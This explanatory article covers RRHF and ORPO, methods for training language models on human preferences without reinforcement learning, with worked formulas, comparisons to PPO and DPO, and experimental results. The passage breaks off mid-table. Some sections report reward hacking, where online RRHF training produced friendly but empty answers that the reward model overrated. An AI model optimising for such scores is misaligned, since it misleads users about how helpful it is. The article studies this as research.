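# RRHF and ORPO: training language models on preferences without reinforcement learning

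## What problem were RRHF and ORPO designed to solve?

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) are methods for training a language model to favour answers that people prefer. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University published RRHF in April 2023. A group at KAIST, a South Korean university, published ORPO in March 2024. Both groups wanted a method that was simpler and needed fewer computing resources than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT.

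RLHF fits a separate model, the reward model, to human comparisons of answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. Human labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Preference training has since become one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The reinforcement learning step in RLHF takes a lot of computation and is hard to get working reliably. RRHF and ORPO avoid it by working directly on the probabilities that a language model gives to whole answers.

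### How a language model scores an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a complete answer y, with m tokens, to a prompt x is the product of those steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

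Scoring an existing answer doesn't require the model to generate any text. The software runs the prompt and answer through the model once and records the probability of each token in the answer. It then adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product of many small numbers quickly becomes too small for a computer to represent.

An answer's total probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the total and nearly always lowers it. For example, a 4-token answer in which every token has probability 0.5 has a total probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, while a 20-token answer in which every token has probability 0.8 has a total of 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115. The short answer is about five times as probable, even though each of its tokens is less probable than those in the long answer.

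Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, also called the length-normalised log-probability. In the example it is −0.69 for the short answer and −0.22 for the long one, so the long answer now scores higher. The exponential of the average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.5 and 0.8. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what models retain from their training data, uses this quantity to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. The score is convenient, but *MARS* (2024) points out that it is not a true probability distribution.

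The choice matters more once training optimizes the score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), whose later method *SimPO* also trains on average log-probability, explain that if the score is a plain sum and the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate that answer's token probabilities to make up for its length. When they removed the averaging from SimPO, the model drifted towards longer and worse answers.

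Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length, but it doesn't make the score neutral to length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that tokens near the end of a response tend to get higher probabilities than those near the beginning, which raises the average for long responses. *LBR* (2026) finds a similar effect in recommendation systems, where longer items often contain a larger share of easily predicted tokens.

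### Imitation, preference pairs and the reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Trainers collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of each answer token by minimising

L_SFT = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as the model's original training on raw text, except that, as Lambert notes, the prompt tokens don't count towards it, so the model learns only to produce the answer. Every example is an answer to copy. The loss has no term for a worse answer, so it can't represent a preference between two fluent replies.

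A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, and a single ranking can yield many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so such data contains a fair amount of disagreement.

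The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is about 82%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In this example, the loss is 0.20 if people preferred the first answer and 1.70 if they preferred the second.

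*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists two ways in which real preferences violate the formula's assumptions. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators can want different things. Both problems affect RLHF and any other method whose rankings come from a reward model of this type.

### Why PPO needs four models

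Once the reward model is trained, classic RLHF uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Left alone, this loop would exploit the reward model's mistakes. PPO therefore maximises a penalised reward, which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, write as

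R̃(x, y) = R(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

R is the reward model's score, π is the language model in training, and ρ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and training has raised its log-probability from −50 to −35. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which leaves a penalised reward of 0.5. An answer that scores 1.2 and whose log-probability has risen by only 2 has a higher penalised reward, 1.0. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

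The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi restate the result that, without the penalty, the best possible strategy puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer and ignores minority preferences.

A standard PPO run keeps four models in use. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement:

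| Model | Starting point | Changes in training? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Writes the answers; this is the model people will use |
| Reference | SFT model | No | Supplies ρ for the KL penalty |
| Reward | Fitted to human comparisons | No | Scores each finished answer |
| Value | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward to come |

The value model is the least intuitive of these. A score of 1.2 is good for a hard prompt but bad for an easy one, so PPO needs an expected score to compare it with. The value model supplies one at every token. The difference between the outcome and this expectation, called the advantage, determines whether PPO raises or lowers that token's probability and how strongly. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists the value model as doubling the training compute. *RPEG* (2026),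 a paper on training infrastructure, still describes PPO with the same four models, two of which are trained.

Yuan and colleagues objected to this set-up because four large models take up a lot of memory and need elaborate software as they grow, and because PPO is sensitive to its many settings, which control how conservatively the policy is updated, how the reward is built and how the advantage is estimated.

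### What DPO removed and what it kept

A month after RRHF, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, another alternative to PPO. DPO became the baseline for most later work, including ORPO.

The derivation starts from the same goal as PPO, to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. That problem has a known exact solution. The ideal model π* takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

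π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the ideal model:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. Put the language model in training, π, in the place of π*, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

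L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / ρ(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / ρ(y_r | x)] )

This is why DPO can drop the reward model and use the log ratio between the policy and the reference as the score. It also has no value model, and it doesn't sample during training because the pairs are fixed in advance.

DPO still needs the reference model because it is one of the two terms in that ratio, and the KL constraint enters only through it. Raheja and Pochhi argue that the constraint holds at the ideal solution but does not restrain the model during training before it gets there, and they give this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

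Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both have 40 tokens, and DPO training raises the log-probability of the chosen one from −50 to −45 and lowers that of the rejected one from −30 to −35. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Judged by DPO's ratio, the model now ranks the pair correctly, but it still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. Such cases are common. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

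DPO also depends on an SFT stage. The reference is normally the SFT model, ideally the one that generated the responses in the preference data. When no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune one on the chosen responses so that the reference resembles the source of the data. DPO therefore involves two rounds of training, and the second needs the reference model's probabilities as well as the policy's.

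### What RRHF and ORPO set out to change

Yuan and colleagues designed RRHF, which came before DPO, to match PPO's results with a procedure not much harder than SFT. RRHF collects several answers to each prompt before training and teaches the model to rank them, by average log-probability, in the order of human preference. Because it compares answers with one another, it doesn't need a value model to estimate the expected reward. RRHF also drops the reference model. Yuan and colleagues argue that PPO needs a KL term because the model generating its samples keeps changing, whereas RRHF's samples are already fixed. Fixed samples are a reason to expect less exploitation of the reward model, but they don't limit how far the trained model can move.

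RRHF reduces the number of models from four to one or two. The second is a reward model, if one is used to rank the answers, as it was in the main RRHF experiments. The method never maximises a reward score, but a reward model may still have determined which answer ranks first. RRHF and related methods are often called reward-free, which is therefore accurate only for the loss.

By March 2024, many users had already dropped the reward model by using DPO. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) aimed to remove the reference model too, and to merge the SFT and preference stages into one. ORPO starts from a model that has had no SFT and trains it once on preference pairs, teaching it to imitate the chosen response while a weighted extra term penalises the rejected one. Both methods still need human judgments.

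### The benchmarks behind the claims

Most of the later comparisons between these methods use three tests of chat ability. In all three, another language model judges the responses, because human evaluation is slow and costly.

AlpacaEval 2 measures a model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. Longer answers tend to win, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The length-controlled version appeared a month after ORPO, whose headline scores are raw win rates.

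Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), consists of 500 difficult prompts, many of them technical. The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 twice, with the order swapped the second time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. MT-Bench is the worst of the three benchmarks at telling models apart. Among 20 leading models, it could confidently separate 22.6% of pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

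GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But model judges can favor padded answers. When Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. Lambert warns that many preference-trained models of this period scored much higher on AlpacaEval and similar tests without becoming much better in ordinary use.

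## How does RRHF train a model from ranked responses?

RRHF, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, trains a model on several rated answers to each prompt. Its loss has two terms. The first trains the model to give higher-rated answers higher probabilities, and the second trains it to imitate the top-rated answer.

### Collecting and rating the answers

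The answers can come from any source. Yuan and colleagues mention the starting model, the model in training, other systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and human experts. The mix can change during training. PPO learns only from answers the model in training has recently written, while RRHF can reuse any existing answers, including poor ones, which supply the lower end of the ranking.

In most of the main experiments, each prompt had six answers. Two were the chosen and rejected responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot replies. The starting model generated the other four by beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once. Ordinary beam search tends to return nearly identical answers, so Yuan and colleagues also used a version that penalises similarity between them.

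A person or a model then gives each answer yᵢ a score rᵢ. These experiments used a publicly available reward model trained on the same dataset. Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a chatbot called Wombat. For Wombat, ChatGPT rated five answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and each answer's score was the total of its ratings. When sampling and scoring are finished before training begins, only one model has to be in memory during training.

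### The ranking loss

The model in training gives each answer its own score, the average log-probability:

pᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) / |yᵢ|

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. The ranking loss compares these scores with the ratings, one pair of answers at a time:

L_rank = sum of max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) over all pairs in which rᵢ < rⱼ

A pair of answers adds to the loss only if the model gives the lower-rated answer a higher average log-probability, and the amount added is the difference between the two averages. Six answers with different ratings make 15 pairs.

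Suppose a scorer rates answer A above B and B above C, and the model's average log-probabilities are −1.2 for A, −0.9 for B and −1.5 for C.

| Worse answer | Better answer | p of worse minus p of better | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | A | −1.5 − (−1.2) = −0.3 | 0 |
| C | B | −1.5 − (−0.9) = −0.6 | 0 |

Only B and A are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.3. Near this point the loss equals p_B − p_A. Its derivative is +1 with respect to p_B and −1 with respect to p_A, so a training step lowers p_B and raises p_A. The derivative with respect to p_C is zero. If p_A and p_B moved at the same speed, they would meet at −1.05, where the ranking loss reaches zero and stops changing them. In a real model all the answers depend on the same parameters, so their scores do not move this independently or evenly.

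The pushes add up when several pairs are wrong. If the model had the order reversed, with −1.5 for A, −1.2 for B and −0.9 for C, the loss would be 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. A would get an upward push of 2 and C a downward push of 2. The pushes on B would cancel, because the pair with A pushes it down and the pair with C pushes it up.

The loss has no margin, so it stops pushing once A's score reaches B's. While the order is wrong, the push is as strong for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 3. DPO's push instead fades gradually as the model separates the two answers, and never quite reaches zero. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) identifies the constant push as a weakness of RRHF, because it drives down the worse answer at full strength however small the error. In that study, multiplying the push by larger factors made the model worse, and even a factor of 0.1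 did some harm.

### The imitation term and its weight

A model can reach zero ranking loss and still perform poorly. Average log-probabilities of −6.0, −6.1 and −6.2 for A, B and C are in the right order, but the model then gives the tokens of A, the best answer, a typical probability of about 0.0025, so it would almost never write that answer. The loss is also zero if all three scores are equal.

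RRHF therefore adds the SFT loss on the top-rated answer, y_best:

L_ft = −log π(y_best | x)

L = L_rank + L_ft

This term keeps raising A's probability after the ranking loss has reached zero. If imitating A also makes a similar answer such as B more probable, and B overtakes A again, the ranking loss becomes positive.

Yuan and colleagues give the two terms equal weight, but their printed formula for L_ft sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, while the p in the ranking loss is an average. If A has 100 tokens, its summed SFT loss is 120, compared with a ranking loss of 0.3. The gradient of the SFT loss pushes up the log-probability of each token in A with a strength of 1, and the misordered pair adds only 1/100. If B also has 100 tokens, the ranking loss pushes down the log-probability of each with a strength of 1/100. Training on the printed formula would be close to ordinary SFT on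 the best answer, with a slight correction from the ranking that would get weaker as answers got longer.

If the software also averages the SFT loss over tokens, that loss is 1.2 in the example, and each term pushes up the probability of A's tokens with a strength of 1/100. The ranking then meaningfully affects what the model learns. Anyone who reimplements RRHF with "equal weights" must choose between these two quite different balances.

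### Forerunners in summarisation

The ranking loss comes from research on summarising news articles. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) observed in *BRIO* that imitating one reference summary per article doesn't teach a model to compare two other summaries. They tested BART, a widely used summarisation model, on pairs of its own summaries. They counted a summary as better if it had a higher ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the human-written reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

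BRIO has the model write 16 candidate summaries of each article, orders them by ROUGE, and trains on a ranking loss plus the usual imitation loss. This raised the figure from 54.8% to 79.6%. Some reference summaries in the data contained the stray phrase "click here", left over from web pages, and BART, trained by imitation alone, copied it into 96 of its test summaries. The BRIO model never produced it, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so the ranking loss trained the model to avoid it.

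BRIO's loss has a margin δ, multiplied by the number of places between two candidates in the ranking, and RRHF's does not. With δ = 0.1, A would have to beat B by 0.1 and C by 0.2 before the loss reached zero, and the loss in the worked example would be 0.4 instead of 0.3. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because tuning it took time and because they thought the distance between places in the ranking meant little for their data. They reported good results without it.

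The other difference is the weight on the ranking loss. In BRIO's tests on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a weight of 1 raised one version of the ROUGE score from 44.3 to 46.0, a weight of 100 raised it to 47.8, and a weight of 1,000 raised it to 46.8. For RRHF, Yuan and colleagues got worse results with weights of 10 and 100 than with 1. These findings don't conflict, because the two sets of weights are on different scales. BRIO divides an answer's log-probability by its length raised to a power that varies by dataset. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles the power was 2, so for a 60-token summary a weight of 100 acts like a weight of about 1.7 on the average log-probability. For a set of BBC articles the power was 0.6, so for a 25-token summary a weight of 100 acts like a weight of about 360.

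Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the ranking loss alone, without the imitation loss. It was good at choosing among summaries written by another model but could no longer write its own. Their explanation is that the ranking loss concerns only the score of a whole summary, and the imitation loss is needed to keep the probability sensibly spread over the summary's tokens.

Later that year, a group at Google developed a similar method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) compared several losses for ranking a model's candidate summaries. The losses used total log-probabilities, not averages. A simple pairwise loss with a fixed margin improved the average ROUGE score by 4.3% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.5% for BRIO's loss.

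They also tested ways to stop the model from drifting. An imitation loss gave a gain of 4.06%, and a KL penalty, which needs a frozen reference model, gave 4.09%. The similar gains support RRHF's later choice to do without a reference model, at least for summarisation with fixed candidates. The gain was still 3.5% without either the loss or the penalty, so ranking without imitation doesn't always ruin a model's ability to write, although it did in BRIO.

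Both methods ranked summaries by their similarity to a reference. RRHF applied the idea to human preferences in open-ended dialogue, where many good answers look nothing like each other. A month later, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for summaries, keeping SLiC's margin and its use of total log-probability. All these methods can easily use a different source for the ranking. *BRIDO* (2025), for example, uses the same kind of loss as BRIO but ranks each summary by its similarity to the other candidates, to reduce invented content.

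### How RRHF relates to SFT, reward models and PPO

Yuan and colleagues present RRHF as an extension of SFT and of reward model training. If each prompt has a single fixed answer, there are no pairs to rank, so only the imitation loss is left and RRHF is identical to SFT.

They also argue that an RRHF model doubles as a reward model, since its average log-probability is a score for any answer. They write that RRHF is "exactly" training a reward model if people supply the ratings. The score does the same job as a reward model's, but the training is different. A reward model normally learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, a form of binary cross-entropy, which RRHF replaces with a ranking loss, as *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) notes. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two scores corresponds to the probability that people prefer the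 first answer. RRHF's ranking loss only trains the model to score the better answer higher, so the size of the difference has no such meaning. The log-probabilities behind RRHF's scores also have to work for generating text, a constraint that an ordinary reward model doesn't face.

PPO and RRHF both train a model to give answers that get high rewards. PPO's updates depend on the size of each reward, through the advantage, while RRHF only compares the rewards of different answers to the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues consider these comparisons easier to learn from.

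RRHF began as a practical recipe, but Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, later gave its ranking loss a derivation like DPO's. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The ideal model is then

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = log π*(y | x) + log Z(x). As in DPO, the log Z(x) term cancels when subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. With the model being trained, π, in place of π*, the loss max(0, r_worse − r_better) becomes max(0, log π(y_worse | x) − log π(y_better | x)).

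This version matches RRHF only partly, because it uses total log-probabilities and leaves out the imitation loss. Its formula, unlike DPO's, has no reference model, so an answer's ideal probability depends only on its reward. The formula therefore favours fluent text only if the reward does, which is another reason RRHF needs the imitation term.

### In what sense is RRHF reward-free?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides preference training into reward-based methods, such as PPO, and reward-free methods, such as DPO and RRHF, which train the language model directly on preferences or rankings.

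Only the order of the scores affects RRHF's training. In the worked example, the scorer might have given A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0, or of 3, 2 and 1. The ranking loss is 0.3 either way, and the imitation loss is also the same because A is still the best answer.

In RRHF's main experiments, a reward model ranked the responses, and it agreed with the human choice on only 68.5% of test pairs. When the reward model ranks two responses incorrectly, RRHF learns the wrong order. Methods of this kind can in theory learn from human rankings alone, but Mao and colleagues say that researchers often have a reward model rank extra responses because human rankings are expensive.

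Using only the order also discards information about how certain the ranking is. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead of 0.1 over B means people would prefer A about 52.5% of the time. RRHF corrects that pair as strongly as one where the preference is nearly certain.

Two later methods use the size of the scores as well as their order. One, by Mao and colleagues, trains the model so that differences in log-probability, measured relative to a reference model, are proportional to differences in reward. In their tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this did better than the order-based methods in dialogue and summarisation, but it requires a reference model, which RRHF had removed.

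*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) keeps RRHF's loss but multiplies each pair's contribution by σ(rⱼ − rᵢ), the logistic function of the score gap. With A at 2.0 and B at 1.9, the contribution in the example falls from 0.3 to about 0.16. With B at −2.0, it would be about 0.29. How much this helps depends on the scale of the scores. In some of the paper's experiments, the score was the share of comparisons an answer won, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight then ranges only from 0.5 to 0.73, so pairs with close scores still contribute substantially.

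A ranking doesn't have to come from a reward model. SLiC-HF's experiments on summaries of Reddit posts compared three sources of rankings: an ordinary reward model that scored eight sampled summaries separately, a ranking model that compared two summaries and output only which was better, and existing human comparisons used directly. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the ranking model ranked a summary above the human-written reference. The SFT model scored 45.0%. Training raised this to 82.4% with the reward model, 86.2% with the ranking model and 82.9% with the human comparisons.

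The comparison favours the ranking model, which was used both to supply the training data and to judge the results. Training without any reward or ranking model still gave most of the improvement, but it was less stable. The summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop. They suspect the cause was the human data, which compared summaries written by other models.

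The quality of the ranking can determine whether training improves or worsens the model. Hiss and colleagues used their weighted version of RRHF to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on school maths problems that it already solved every time, ranking its correct solutions by quality. Before training, the model got 67.8% of test problems right on a single attempt. This rose to 70.3% when a much larger model ranked the solutions, and fell to 64.6% when the ranking was random. When the small model ranked its own solutions, its rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the larger model's, and accuracy fell to 55.4%.

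## Did RRHF match reinforcement learning in tests?

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that RRHF did about as well as PPO, both on a reward model's scores and in a small human comparison. A year later, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the same dataset with a newer model. PPO did far better than RRHF, which did no better than SFT. The choice of training answers may explain part of the conflict, because it strongly affected RRHF's results in the original tests.

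### The main experiment

Yuan and colleagues started from three models with 7 billion parameters each. LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, had not been trained to follow instructions. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. Yuan and colleagues made the third model, Alpaca-sft, by fine-tuning Alpaca on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

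The researchers trained each model with PPO and with RRHF, then used a reward model to score the answers to test prompts. Most scores are negative, and higher is better. The three RRHF columns differ in which answers RRHF ranked. For the first two, it ranked the dataset's two responses along with four sampled from the starting model, and for the last, only the dataset's responses.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF, ordinary beam search | RRHF, diverse beam search | RRHF, dataset responses only |
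|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.27 | −1.34 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 | −1.02 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.14 | −1.19 | −1.31 |

When training started from Alpaca, the best starting point, PPO and RRHF both scored −1.03. A second round of RRHF training, using fresh samples from the trained model, raised its score to −0.96. The dataset's chosen responses averaged −1.24 and its rejected responses −1.48, so a difference of 0.01 is negligible and one of 0.07 is small.

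When training started from LLaMA, RRHF's large lead over PPO came mostly from its access to better text. RRHF reached −1.31 from the dataset's responses alone, so LLaMA's own samples added almost nothing. PPO learns only from what the model in training writes, and LLaMA wrote poor answers. The ability to use better text is a real advantage of RRHF, but the result is little evidence about whether a model learns more from a ranking loss than from PPO when both use the same answers.

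In a fairer comparison with PPO, Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train Alpaca on four responses per prompt that it had generated itself, without the dataset's responses. It reached a score of −1.08, slightly behind PPO. The comparison was still uneven because PPO kept drawing new samples as the model improved.

The human evaluation was also nearly even. Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Alpaca-based models, and RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. An earlier version of the paper reported 28 wins, 52 ties and 20 losses. In that version, RRHF also beat the dataset's chosen responses 60 times and lost to them 8 times.

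With only 52 decided pairs, RRHF's true share of decided comparisons could plausibly lie anywhere between 39% and 65%. The result is compatible with equal quality or a moderate lead for either method. The workers also often disagreed. On 30 pairs that all of them labelled, two workers gave the same label 57.7% of the time on average. Most disagreements involved one worker calling a tie, and the labels directly contradicted each other in about 16% of cases.

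### Which conclusions the experiment supports

The same reward model ranked RRHF's training answers, supplied PPO's reward and scored the test answers. The test scores therefore measure how well each method learned to produce answers that this model scored highly. They don't show whether either method exploited the model's mistakes, since it would overrate the same kinds of answers in the test as in training. Yuan and colleagues recognised that human preferences could differ from the reward model's scores, which is why they ran the human comparison.

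The PPO baseline is a weaker point. Yuan and colleagues mainly took its settings from trlX, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, which had used them for a 6-billion-parameter model from another family. The choice was reasonable because the library's example for this dataset used the same reward model. But PPO is sensitive to its settings, as Yuan and colleagues themselves point out, and settings that suit one model may not be the best for another. They ran RRHF with ordinary fine-tuning settings, so the experiment supports their claim that RRHF needs little tuning, but it can't establish how RRHF compares with well-tuned PPO.

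Yuan and colleagues observed that RRHF's answers contained more detail, but in one of the paper's examples the RRHF answer was less safe than the much shorter response from the dataset. A user who has just heard that vinegar whitens clothes asks about using Clorox as well. The RRHF model agrees, explains that Clorox is a brand of bleach and suggests baking soda too. Mixing bleach with vinegar releases chlorine gas. The dataset's response only warned that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar.

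### RRHF as a best-of-n learner

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. It improves quality without any training, but the model has to generate n answers each time. Yuan and colleagues found that an RRHF model's average test reward was close to the average reward of the best answer in each training group. They concluded that RRHF teaches a model to produce a single answer about as good as the best of the samples it trained on.

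The runs that started from Alpaca show where the pattern holds:

| Training answers | Average reward of all answers | Average reward of the best answer | Test reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Ordinary beam search and dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Diverse beam search and dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
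| Second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first four rows, the test reward is 0.03 to 0.07 below the best-answer average. This fits the loss, which includes direct imitation of the top-rated answer. It also explains why RRHF made Alpaca worse when training used the dataset alone. The best answers in the dataset averaged −1.28, below Alpaca's starting score of −1.18.

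The last two rows come from the iterated runs. After training on samples from the original Alpaca, Yuan and colleagues drew new samples from the trained model, trained on those, and repeated the process. Between the first round and the third, the best-answer average rose by 0.30 but the test reward rose by only 0.08, which widened the gap between them to 0.29. So "best-of-n learner" describes one round of RRHF well but doesn't reliably predict the results of further rounds. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because Yuan and colleagues cut off test answers after the first turn of dialogue but didn't cut the training answers.

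People noticed little difference between the rounds. In the earlier version's human comparison, the second-round model beat the first-round model eight times, never lost, and tied the other 92.

### What the ranking loss added

RRHF trains a model both to rank answers and to imitate the best one. To test whether the ranking loss was necessary, Yuan and colleagues removed it and retrained Alpaca on the same beam-search samples. The test reward was −1.14, compared with −1.03 for full RRHF and −1.18 for the original Alpaca. Imitation alone therefore produced 0.04 of the 0.15 improvement, and the ranking loss produced the other 0.11.

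The size of this effect also suggests that the ranking loss carried more weight in practice than the printed formula implies. If the software had summed the imitation loss over tokens, as the formula does, the ranking loss would have been a slight correction, and removing it should have changed little. However, each version was run only once, and the same reward model did the scoring.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their claim that a model trained with RRHF can also serve as a reward model. They used average log-probability to pick the better response in each of the dataset's test pairs. LLaMA, Alpaca and the PPO-trained Alpaca all agreed with the human choice between 45% and 47% of the time, worse than guessing. The reward model that had ranked the answers for RRHF training agreed 68.49% of the time. Alpaca agreed 61.75% of the time after RRHF, so it had learned a good part of the reward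 model's ability to pick the response people preferred.

A model that ranks answers well does not necessarily write better ones. The PPO model picked the right response only 46% of the time, yet its own answers scored about as well as RRHF's. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes a similar result from Tang and colleagues. Models trained on fixed preference data were better at telling good answers from bad, but models that kept generating new answers during training produced better text.

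### When RRHF trained on its own new answers

In the iterated runs, the set of answers stayed fixed within each round. Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version of RRHF, which is much more like PPO because the model keeps writing new answers during training and a reward model scores them as they arrive.

The average reward rose to 0.34, far above the −0.94 of the third iterated round. But the answers had become friendly and empty, a style that the reward model rated highly whether or not it helped the user. An early draft of the paper had already warned that online sampling becomes unstable if the model writes some bad answers that score highly. RRHF ranks such an answer first and trains the model to imitate it, so the next batch contains more like it. With fixed samples, the reward model can still rank a bad answer first, but training can't add worse ones to the set.

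A KL penalty solved the problem by lowering the reward of answers that had become much more probable since the start of training. Computing the penalty requires a frozen reference model, which RRHF was meant to avoid. Online RRHF with the penalty therefore uses three models: the one in training, the reward model and the reference model. PPO uses only one more, the value model. RRHF stays simple only if the training answers are kept fixed, at least for long stretches.

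The same failure occurred in a smaller test on IMDB film reviews. The model had to continue the opening of a review in a positive direction, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Yuan and colleagues started from a fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared their results with PPO results that Ramamurthy and colleagues had reported earlier. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, and a low value usually indicates fluent writing.

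| Method | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.796 | 42.9 |
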